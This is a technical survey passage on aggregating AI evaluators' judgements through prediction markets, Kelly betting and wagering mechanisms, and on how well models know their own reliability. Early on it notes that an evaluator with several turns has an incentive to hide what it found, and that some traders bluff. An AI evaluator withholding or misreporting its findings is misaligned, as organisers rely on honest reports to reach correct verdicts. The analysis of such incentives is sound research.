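With signals of this second kind, traders also wait as long as they can. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, prove that, of any two traders, the one whose last turn comes later reveals its information only after the other has finished trading. They report that in a 2010 laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, human traders who knew the order of trading in advance showed the strategic behaviour that Chen and colleagues had predicted.

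A panel whose members all judge the same answer resembles the first case, at least if their errors are independent. Copies of one model would add the same evidence several times. If each evaluator instead inspects a different component, and the system is safe only if every component is, their findings resemble the coin tosses. An evaluator with several turns then has a reason to hide what it found.

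The simplest remedy is to give each evaluator only one turn, since a risk-neutral trader is honest on its last turn. The organiser must make sure nobody trades again under another name. Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payments for later trades by a constant factor each time. They prove that with two traders, the price then approaches the correct probability exponentially fast, even if some early trades are bluffs.

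### Strategic traders over many rounds

Ostrovsky shows that bluffing need not distort the final price if trading continues long enough. For a large class of securities, called "separable", the price converges in every Nash equilibrium to the security's expected value given all traders' pooled information, however their signals are related. A security is not separable if, under some prior, every trader expects it to be worth the same amount whatever signal they receive, even though its actual value varies.

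For example, suppose two traders each toss a fair coin, and a security pays 1 if the coins match. Whatever a trader's own coin shows, the chance of a match is one half, so the price can stay at 0.50 forever, even though the two traders together know the answer.

Evaluators with independent errors don't have this problem. Ostrovsky proves that a security is separable if its value rises with a sum of the traders' signals, and the posterior probability on such a panel rises with the sum of the evaluators' log-odds.

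The theorem describes a limit, so it gives no guarantee about the price after five trades. It also leaves open whether the undiscounted game always has an equilibrium. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, add that a small change in the traders' private information can stop a separable security from aggregating information. If traders can buy more signals, almost every security aggregates information once those signals are cheap enough.

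### What a trader has to know

To update the price correctly, an evaluator has to know its own competence, but it doesn't need to know the others' competence, how they voted or how many have traded. For example, Evaluator 5 updates a price of 0.63 in the same way whether one evaluator or twenty produced it.

Each trader must trust that the market opened at the base rate and that earlier traders updated honestly and correctly. The equilibrium proofs require more. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) lists the standard assumptions: all traders start from the same prior, are rational and risk-neutral, and know this about each other. An organiser who instructs AI models to follow the updating rule may not need all of these assumptions, but does need the models to follow the rule accurately.

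Mistakes about competence do as much harm here as under the log-odds rule. If evaluator 5 believes it is right 99% of the time, it will raise the price from 0.63 to 0.994. It loses 0.83b on average by doing so, but the organiser learns this only when the market resolves, after acting on the verdict.

### Whether language models use prices this way

The most direct evidence comes from *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), in which language models traded under the logarithmic rule. In each market, three models took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds. Three independent coin-flip signals jointly determined the answer to a question about a company's profits, and each model saw only some of the signals. The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so the models didn't have to calculate it. The main experiment covered 1,772 markets and eight models,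 from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

The models did well when the inference was short. In the two easier designs, the median market ended with a price of almost 1 for the correct answer. In the third design, each model saw one of three signals, and the correct answer was "yes" only if all three signals were "yes". When they are, the ideal prices after the three models' first trades are 0.25, 0.50 and 1, because each model should infer from the price that the models before it saw "yes". The median market reached only 0.73.

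In the hardest design, each model saw the other two models' signals but not its own, and the answer was "yes" only if exactly two of the three signals were "yes". All three were "yes", so the correct answer was "no". The first two traders should set the price at 0.50, and the third should infer from those trades that its own signal is "yes" and the answer is "no". The median price of the correct answer was 0.50, equal to chance.

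In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the strongest models available. They did better than weaker models in the three easier designs. In the hardest, they didn't find the answer more often, but they tended to leave the price near 0.50 where the weaker models had been confidently wrong. Galanis also cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices absorbed less than half of the traders' private information.

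These experiments are only partly relevant to a panel of evaluators. Their signals determine the answer exactly, whereas an evaluator's signal is a noisy indication of it. The models failed at reasoning about what their predecessors knew about each other, which a panel member doesn't have to do. A panel member has to weight the price and its own evidence correctly, which the experiments didn't measure.

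Some evidence suggests that models stay close to a market price when they can find one. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models with web access forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Each model's probabilities correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the betting odds, and none beat the odds on the Brier score, a measure of squared forecasting error. Three models lost money on bets against the market's favourite, and the fourth made only five such bets.

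Ding and colleagues conclude that the models were largely restating the price. But Gemini cited the odds in only 12% of its forecasts and still ended up close to them, so it may have reached similar numbers from the same public information. Also, a trader that knows nothing beyond what the price reflects is right not to move it. On an evaluation panel, however, each model has examined the item itself, so a model that copied the price would discard its own evidence.

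Another approach is to tell the model how to use the price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) prompts a model to take the market's probability as its prior and revise it using text evidence, then averages the revised probability with the market's. In its example, a price of 45% becomes a forecast of 55.5%. The averaging may guard against overreaction, but it gives the new evidence too little weight if the model has already updated correctly.

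A more direct test would be to show a model the same item at several prices and measure how its report changes. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the report should rise one for one with the log-odds of the price. If every evaluator on the panel of five gave the log-odds of the price only 80% of their proper weight, earlier votes would lose influence with each new trade. The final price would be 0.57 instead of 0.72, and the panel's accuracy would fall from 90.0% to 88.2%.

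## Repeated markets that learn reliability from winnings

In the markets described so far, every evaluator starts each question with the same amount of money, so its past record has no effect on the price. If evaluators carry their winnings and losses from one question to the next, those that forecast well grow richer and have more influence on later prices. Wealth can then serve as a measure of competence, even when an evaluator misjudges its own competence. This works only if somebody establishes the true answers to the earlier questions.

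### Wealth as a learned weight

In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) analyse Kelly traders betting on a long series of yes-or-no questions. Let wᵢ be trader i's share of all the money before a given question. The price is then the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs bᵢ, p = Σ wᵢbᵢ.

A trader whose belief b is above the price stakes a fraction (b − p)/(1 − p) of its money on "yes". If the answer is "yes", each unit staked earns a profit of (1 − p)/p, so the trader's money grows by a factor of

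1 + [(b − p)/(1 − p)] × [(1 − p)/p] = b/p.

If the answer is "no", the trader keeps a fraction (1 − b)/(1 − p) of its money. Traders who bet on "no" end up with the same two factors. After a "yes", trader i's share is therefore

new wᵢ = wᵢbᵢ/p = wᵢbᵢ/Σ wⱼbⱼ.

This is Bayes' rule. Suppose exactly one trader's beliefs are the true probabilities, and wᵢ is the prior probability that this trader is i. The formula then gives the posterior probability that this trader is i after one more answer.

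In the panel of five, the price was 0.52. Evaluator 1's share of the money rises from 20% to 35% if the answer turns out to be correct and falls to 4% if it is incorrect. One unlucky question can remove most of the best evaluator's influence, but the evaluator soon recovers it. If all five evaluators start with equal shares and are right as often as their competences predict over the next 20 questions, evaluator 1 ends up with more than 99% of the money.

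Repeating the market also limits the damage from overconfidence. Suppose again that evaluator 5, whose competence is 0.6, believes it is right 99% of the time. If evaluators keep their winnings, evaluator 5 loses 98% of its money the first time it bets at a price of one half and is wrong. It has a 78% chance of being wrong at least once in three questions.

### Regret to the best trader

The log loss of a forecast is −ln of the probability it gave to the true answer. Let L be the total log loss of the market's prices over T questions, and Lᵢ that of trader i's beliefs. On each question, trader i's share changes by the ratio of its own probability for the true answer to the market's. After T questions, the share is therefore wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ), where wᵢ is now its starting share. No share can exceed 1, so

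L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

Learning theorists call the difference L − Lᵢ regret. If five traders start with equal wealth, the market's regret relative to the best of them is at most ln 5, or about 1.61, however many questions there are. The bound holds even if the traders' errors are correlated, their competence changes over time, or an adversary chooses the answers.

The best trader in this sense is the one with the lowest log loss, which may not be the one that is right most often. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time but always reports 99.9% confidence has an average log loss of 0.692. A well-calibrated evaluator that is right 60% of the time has an average log loss of 0.673, so in the long run it would take the overconfident evaluator's money.

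### The best trader is not the best vote

Consider two evaluators with competences of 0.9 and 0.6. Over 20 questions, a typical record is 18 right answers for the first and 12 for the second. The ratio of their wealth is then

(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²)/(0.6¹² × 0.4⁸) ≈ 1,050.

The log-odds rule gives the two evaluators weights of 2.20 and 0.41, a ratio of about five to one. The wealth ratio keeps growing with every question because it measures how likely it is that one evaluator is a better forecaster than the other. The vote weights stay fixed because the evidence added by a single vote doesn't change.

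On the panel of five, this concentration of wealth does not harm the verdict, because evaluator 1 also decides every item under the log-odds rule. Accuracy rises from 89.8% to 90.0%. The probabilities also improve, with the price's average log loss per question falling from 0.53 under equal wealth to 0.33 once evaluator 1 owns nearly everything. Correctly combining all five signals would lower it further, to 0.27.

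Other panels lose accuracy as well. Suppose three evaluators have competences of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.75. Their log-odds weights are 1.39, 1.10 and 1.10, so any two can outvote the third, and the best rule is a simple majority. Its accuracy is

0.8 × (1 − 0.25²) + 0.2 × 0.75² = 86.25%.

A market in which the first evaluator has won all the money is right only 80% of the time. Identifying that evaluator also takes a long time, because the logarithm of the ratio of its wealth to either rival's grows by an average of 0.06 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.73. Luck therefore matters more than skill for roughly the first 140 questions.

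An organiser who can settle 20 questions has 20 labelled test items, and could count each evaluator's right answers instead of running a market. Evaluators who get 18 and 12 right receive Bayesian vote weights of 1.85 and 0.37, close to the ideal weights. For evaluators with fixed competences, counting therefore uses the labels better than betting does. Betting helps more when evaluators are surer about some items than others, because a count ignores how sure they were.

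Another remedy is to change who trades. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) treats every group of m experts as a single expert, so the benchmark is the best group. An organiser of a Kelly market could similarly add a fourth trader that multiplies the three evaluators' odds. If their errors are independent, this trader's average log loss is 0.35, against 0.50 for the best evaluator, so it gradually acquires the money and the price approaches the correct probability. If the evaluators share many errors, the fourth trader is overconfident and can go broke, but the regret bound still limits how much worse the market can do than its best trader.

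### Smaller bets

Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of what Kelly's formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader behaves exactly like a full Kelly trader with the belief

b′ = λb + (1 − λ)p,

which lies between its own belief and the price. The market price becomes Σ λᵢwᵢbᵢ/Σ λᵢwᵢ, so a trader's influence depends on its confidence as well as its wealth. A trader can also learn its own λ by dividing its trust between itself and the market, and shifting it towards whichever forecasts better. If it starts with an even division, it can never lose more than half its money.

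Smaller bets slow the concentration of wealth. Kets, Pennock and colleagues, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated two traders who bet 100,000 times on an event with a probability of 0.6. One always believed the probability was 0.3 and the other 0.8. With full Kelly bets, the second trader won all the money and the price settled at 0.8. When both staked 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the price averaged about 0.6. However, Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Far from the madding crowd*, found that prices in such markets generally do not converge to the true probability, although when several traders survive, the average price is closer to it than any one trader's belief.

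These traders hold fixed beliefs about one repeated event, whereas evaluators receive a new signal for each item. An older design from machine learning is closer to an evaluation panel. *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification* (Barbu and Lay, 2011) uses classifiers as traders and trains their budgets on labelled examples. In the simplest version, a classifier bets a fixed fraction of its budget on every example and divides the bet among the answers in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. Its budget then changes exactly as a fractional Kelly trader's does. Barbu and Lay prove that when the fraction is small, training moves the budgets towards the weights that give the classifiers' weighted average belief the lowest log loss on the examples.

 

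With small bets, the budgets of the evaluators at 0.8, 0.75 and 0.75 therefore move towards the best average, which gives the first evaluator about 57% of the money. That average produces better probabilities, with a log loss of 0.46 compared with 0.50 for the first evaluator alone. But the first evaluator still outweighs the other two combined, so it decides every verdict and accuracy stays at 80%. The example contradicts a claim in an appendix to *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that a market with full wealth updates has bounded regret to the best fixed average. With full updates, the regret in this example grows by about 0.04 per question without limit. The proof applies an inequality in the wrong direction, and only the bound for the best single trader holds.

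Barbu and Lay's traders were mostly simple rules taken from a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. Each rule bet only on the cases it covered. The market with trained budgets made significantly fewer errors than the same forest with equal weights on 22 of 31 public datasets, and significantly more on none. In a test on 54 CT scans, a trained market found 81.2% of lymph nodes at three false alarms per scan, compared with 79.6% for the standard method AdaBoost.

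### Wagers on a score

Kelly markets need traders that maximise expected log wealth. Wagering mechanisms are designed for traders that maximise their average gain. Each trader states a probability and a wager, and its payout depends on how its forecast scores against the others'. In the weighted-score mechanism of Nicolas Lambert and colleagues, a trader with wager mᵢ and score sᵢ receives

mᵢ × (sᵢ − wager-weighted average of all scores).

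The payouts add up to zero. If the score rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score does, a trader does best by stating its true belief. Its wager is less informative, because a trader wagers the maximum allowed if it expects to beat the average and nothing if it expects to fall short.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, remove this choice. They treat each expert's current weight as its money and automatically wager a small fraction η of it, which gives

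new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)].

With K experts, T questions and losses between 0 and 1, total regret relative to the best expert is at most 2√(T ln K). For five evaluators and 1,000 questions, this bound is 0.08 per question. The guarantee is weak, since the average quadratic losses of evaluators with competences of 0.9 and 0.6 differ by only 0.15.

Freeman and colleagues' rule gives experts no incentive to misreport if they care only about their weight on the next question. Under the usual method, multiplicative weights, an expert can gain influence by misreporting. Suppose it believes that an event has a probability of 0.5 while all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so the expert gains a larger share of the total weight from any added accuracy in that case. It therefore does best by reporting more than 0.5. *On the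 price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that, within a broad class of update rules, only those equivalent to a budget-balanced wagering mechanism are truthful. On forecasts of the 267 games in an American football season, Freeman and colleagues' rule did about as well as multiplicative weights.

### Wagers that depend on the question

A single learned weight can't reflect that one evaluator is better at medicine and another at law. The mechanism that Luo, Pennock and Wang call WALLA lets each language model choose a new wager for every question. Its payout is

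m × (s − B − cm),

where m is the model's wager, s is its score, and B is a benchmark calculated from the other models' forecasts and wagers. The constant c sets a penalty that rises with the square of the wager. If the model expects to beat the benchmark by A, its expected payout is mA − cm². This is greatest at m = A/(2c), or at zero if A is negative. The final forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by their wagers.

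The benchmark can be either the average of the other models' scores or the score of their average forecast. The first version allows a riskless profit. If two other models wager equally and report 0.1 and 0.9, their Brier scores average 0.59 whichever answer is true. A model that reports 0.5 scores 0.75 either way, so it gains influence without having any information about the answer. The second version prevents this, but a model can then sometimes profit when another model's forecast improves.

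Like a Kelly market, WALLA rewards evaluators for being better than the others rather than for adding evidence. In the example with competences of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.75, the two weaker evaluators would lose to the first on average, so they should wager nothing, and accuracy is again 80%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism reduces to a single model if one model dominates. It is more useful when different models are best on different questions.

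Each model chooses its wager with a small neural network that reads the model's hidden state, the numbers it has computed after processing the question. Training changes only this network, not the model. After each question, the payout shows how far the model beat the benchmark, and training moves the network's output towards the wager that would have been best in hindsight. That wager is never negative, so training biases the output upwards. A model that is equally likely to beat the benchmark by 0.2 or miss it by 0.2 should wager nothing, but with c = ½ the average wager it is trained towards is 0.1. This may be why all four models lost money on average in one test, although the loss was statistically clear for only two.

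### What the experiments found

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* tested four small models from 2024: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), MMLU (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). One comparison method weights models by how concentrated their predictions are. Another, stacked generalization, trains a central network on all the models' hidden states.

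| Method | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Equal weights | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| Weights from stated confidence | 74.4% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| Stacked generalization | 82.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| WALLA | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

WALLA beat equal weights on all three datasets, but it beat the best single model only on MedMCQA. It came within two percentage points of the central network without giving anyone access to the models' hidden states.

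The gains were much larger when one model had information that the others lacked. In a test on yes-or-no questions about medical research (PubMedQA), several copies of Aloe answered each question, and one copy chosen at random also received the abstract of the relevant study. Aloe was right 87.6% of the time with the abstract and 63.1% without it. Weighting the copies equally gave 71.7% accuracy with four copies and 67.2% with eight, while WALLA gave 87.0% and 87.1%. The networks had learned to wager almost nothing when the abstract was missing.

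Luo and colleagues also built BayesX, a forecasting test in which the prior probability is 0.1 or 0.9 and useful evidence often makes a good forecast less certain by moving it towards one half. With four copies of Gemma 2, weighting by confidence favoured the uninformed copies and did worse than equal weights. WALLA always gave the informed copy the largest wager, but the combined forecast became less accurate as the number of copies rose from four to twelve.

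Learning reliability from winnings takes many questions with known answers. The experiments trained on 80% of each dataset, or about 8,000 questions for BayesX, 30,000 for PubMedQA, 93,000 for MMLU and 146,000 for MedMCQA. With 8,000 labelled items, an organiser could instead measure a competence of 0.9 to within 0.7 percentage points and use the log-odds rule directly. Learning the wagers is therefore worthwhile mainly when the evaluators' relative reliability changes from item to item. The labels need not all come from the task being judged, since the networks that wagered on ARC-Challenge had trained only on MMLU.

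## Whether AI evaluators know their own reliability

A betting market relies on evaluators knowing how competent they are. Researchers have tested whether AI models do, mostly by comparing the models' stated confidence with how often they are right, and in a few cases by giving them money to bet.

### The cost of a wrong self-estimate

Suppose two evaluators are right 70% of the time and know it, while a third is right 60% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time. At a price of one half in a Kelly market, the first two stake 0.4 each and the third stakes 0.9. The third outweighs the other two combined, so the panel is right 60% of the time. If the third evaluator knew its competence, it would stake 0.2 and decide only the items on which the others disagree. The panel's accuracy would then be

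0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 74.2%.

Extreme claims of reliability are more dangerous with log-odds weights than with linear ones. An evaluator that estimates it is right 99.9% of the time gets a log-odds weight of 6.91, more than the combined 6.78 of eight evaluators at 70%. Its linear weight is only 0.998, so three evaluators at 70% together outweigh it. If this evaluator joins the other eight but is right only 60% of the time, the panel is right 60% of the time with log-odds weights, 81.4% with linear weights and 88.8% with a simple majority vote.

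Overconfidence that all evaluators share does less harm to a log-odds verdict. Suppose every member of the panel of five triples the log-odds of its belief, so that the evaluator with a competence of 0.6 believes 0.77 and the one with 0.9 believes 0.9986. All the log-odds weights triple, so no verdict changes and accuracy stays at 90.0%. In the Kelly market, the strong evaluator was already staking most of its money and can't stake much more, so the weaker evaluators' stakes get closer to its own and accuracy falls from 89.8% to 85.0%. The probabilities get less accurate in both markets. Adding up the inflated log-odds in the running example gives 0.94 instead of 0.72.

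An organiser who uses log-odds weights therefore has most to fear from evaluators that misjudge themselves by different amounts, or in opposite directions.

### Confidence in an answer and competence at a task

In the market models, each evaluator has a single competence q, but a real evaluator is more accurate on some items than on others. It may correctly estimate its average accuracy on a task without being able to identify which of its answers are wrong.

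A panel can be much more accurate if its evaluators know which of their own answers are doubtful. Suppose each of three evaluators is right 90% of the time on half of the items and guesses on the rest, and the items each finds hard are independent of those the others find hard. Each is right 70% of the time on average. If all three bet as if they were 70% reliable on every item, the panel returns the simple majority answer and is right 78.4% of the time. If each knows when it is guessing, it stakes 0.8 on the items it understands and nothing on the others, and the panel's accuracy rises to 85.9%.

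To test whether an evaluator knows its own reliability, researchers measure its calibration and also its discrimination, which is the tendency to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Calibration alone is not enough, because an evaluator that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help anyone find its mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) tested whether models could predict their own success at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Some models, but not all, corrected their estimates after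 failing.

A person can be much less accurate than a model and still be as good at knowing when to doubt an answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score (here an average squared error, so lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right about 70% of the time and scored 0.105. Someone with that accuracy who gave every answer the same confidence could not have scored below 0.20, so the volunteer had a good sense of which answers were right. The result comes from one volunteer and can't be generalized to human judges, but it shows why an evaluator's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would bet.

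### How well calibrated models are

Most tests find that models are overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
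| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |

At a price of one half, a Kelly trader with more than 90% confidence stakes over 80% of its money. GPT-5.2 was right on 72% of the answers it gave with that much confidence, which justifies a stake of 45%.

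Nel also reports a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, by far the worst of the five, but this figure is probably too high. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes". Only 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so GPT-5.2 must often have answered "no" to reach its accuracy, yet it gave a number below one half only once. It seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

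The gap between models' confidence and their accuracy is wider on harder questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that they mostly got wrong. Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 50 percentage points on average. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 85% and 74 points. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the literature, with small models overconfident on most tasks and large models overconfident on difficult ones.

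Some models are underconfident. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two best Brier scores and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, and nearly all its answers had a confidence either near 25% or above 80%. A market with both models would give too little weight to Opus and far too much to Flash-Lite. Ding and colleagues found that the four models that bet on the 2026 World Cup were also underconfident, but favourites won unusually often in that tournament, so any forecaster who followed the odds would have looked too cautious.

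Newer versions of a model do not always forecast better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them no other information. Their Brier scores on recent questions were between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes". Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1.

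Forecasting the news is a different task from judging an answer that the evaluator can read. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the second task and found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured this on eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summaries and code, by having each judge state the probability that a small model's answer was correct.

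| Judges | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Eight small open models (1.1 to 7 billion parameters) | 0.414 |
| Four newer open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 0.299 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 |

A judge that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25, so both groups of open models would have scored better by doing that. The eight small judges were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they assigned the right answer a higher probability only about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, scored only a little better than a constant 50%. Current models may estimate their own reliability better, but an organiser cannot assume that they do.

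### Betting on other models' answers

The experiment closest to a market of AI evaluators is a pilot in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025). Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then predicted whether each answer was right. They saw the question and a short description of the model that had answered it, but not the answer. They worked in four rounds of 25 questions and received the results after each round.

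In nine runs, the three models only made predictions. In the other nine, they started with a million units of an invented currency and also bet between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction at even odds. Each set of nine runs produced 5,400 predictions. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .089).

The size of the stakes was more informative.

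| Stake | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that betting reveals confidence that a plain yes or no hides. A betting market depends on this, but some of the link between larger stakes and higher accuracy has other explanations. In the first round, the models had to spread a million units over 150 bets, so their average stake was below 7,000. By the last round, they had over four million on average. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds, so larger stakes would have gone with higher accuracy even if the models had staked the same share of their money on every bet.

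The bets also seem to reflect knowledge of the six models more than of the questions. Four of the six were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Always predicting "right" for the first four and "wrong" for the other two would have been 86.2% accurate, better than the average in either condition. Grok's betting runs came close to this strategy, predicting success for the four strong models on every question. Recognising a weak model from a description does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

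Even if the stakes measured confidence perfectly, they would be on the wrong scale for votes. The largest bets were at least 40 times as large as the smallest, but accuracies of 98.8% and 73.9% justify linear weights that differ only by a factor of two, or log-odds weights that differ by a factor of four. The shared budget may be responsible, because a trader funding 150 bets from one bankroll benefits from concentrating its money on the safest ones. An organiser who wants to use stakes as vote weights should give evaluators a separate budget for each item.

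### Whether models bet like Kelly traders

An evaluator that knows its competence must also stake the right share of its money. Strong models now nearly meet a simpler requirement, which is to accept a bet only when their stated probability justifies it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked for a probability in some prompts and, in others, offered a bet that won r points if the event occurred and lost one point otherwise. Such a bet is worth taking when the probability exceeds 1/(r + 1).

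GPT-5.6 Terra switched from refusing to accepting close to that threshold. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B were further off, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision described in terms of costs. For the best models, a single stated probability also predicted their other answers almost as well as all their remaining responses combined. But the bets had fixed stakes, so the experiment does not test whether a model would bet the right amount.

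When Wang and colleagues let models decline to answer, the models largely ignored their own stated confidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining earned nothing, so answering raised the expected score only if confidence was above λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% at λ = 10. The models answered nearly everything, even at a penalty of 100 and even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. Applying the formula to the models' stated confidence would have cut GPT-5-mini's average loss from 0.54 to 0.09, on a scale that divides out the size of the penalty. Barkan, by contrast, found that models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but that those estimates were inaccurate. The findings by Smolin and Wilder suggest that part of the disagreement may come from differences in capability, but the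 three experiments also posed different decisions.

When models choose their own stakes, few follow Kelly's formula. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models each bet through a season of English football five times, with instructions to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run. Nearly every model discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning. Yet in 9 of the 25 runs the model used no principled method to set its stakes, and in 7 it wrote code for Kelly's formula but never ran it. Kimi K2.5 ended one run by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently staked a fraction of the Kelly amount and never went bankrupt.

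All five models lost money, with average losses from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Good staking could not have made them profitable, because a Kelly trader's money grows only if its probabilities have a lower log loss than the market's, and the models' log loss was higher. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made it even harder to profit.

In the World Cup experiment, Ding and colleagues report that the correlation between stake and confidence varied by model. It was 0.85 for Grok, a little over 0.5 for Gemini and ChatGPT, and −0.20 for Claude, which put more money on outsiders that it thought the market undervalued. A Kelly stake depends on the gap between belief and price, so staking more on an outsider isn't necessarily a mistake. At a price of one half, however, the gap grows with confidence, so an evaluator whose stakes fell as its confidence rose would wrongly give more weight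 to the votes it was less sure of.

Past results can also distort stakes. For a given belief and price, a Kelly trader stakes the same share of its money whether it has just won or lost. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models that could choose their stakes raised that share by 58% after a loss and by 28% after a win. Depending on the model, 5% to 72% of these games ended in bankruptcy, compared with at most 3% when the stake was fixed at $10.

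The safest arrangement is for the organiser to ask each model for a probability and calculate the Kelly stake from it. This removes errors in staking but not errors in the probabilities. It also means the organiser is again asking evaluators how reliable they are on each item.

### Recalibration and the labels it needs

If an evaluator's confidence is systematically wrong, the organiser can correct it before calculating the stake. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every stated probability by a number T. With T = 3, a stated 95% becomes 73%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also correct an evaluator that leans towards one answer. Both methods are fitted by minimising log loss on items with known answers.

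Afrin and Shihab tested how many labels this takes and whether a correction learned on one task works on another. The table shows results for the eight small judges. A negative change is an improvement.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 16 labels from the same task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Temperature, labels from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
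| Temperature, labels from all the other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the same task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Platt scaling, labels from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |

Recalibrating with only sixteen labels helped in most cases, but the average Brier score fell from 0.414 to 0.243, which is hardly better than the 0.25 of a judge that always gives 50%. Recalibration mostly moved these judges' probabilities close to one half, so they would bet little in a market, which protects the panel from them but doesn't make them useful. Temperature scaling never changes which of two answers a judge considers more likely to be correct, so it cannot improve poor discrimination.

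A correction fitted on another task is riskier for stronger judges. Platt scaling with labels from a different task made the four newer open models worse in 55% of cases and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score by 0.052. Using sixteen labels from the task itself lowered Claude's score by 0.052, to 0.180.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it or some assumption about how the tasks are related. Suppose a judge gives every answer on the new task the same score. The correct probability might be 0.25 or 0.75, depending on how many of the answers are right, and the unlabelled data look identical in both cases. Any method must therefore return the same number for both, and that number is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Even detecting that an old correction no longer works takes many labels. With 1,024 labels from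 each task, their statistical test found only 13% of the failures.

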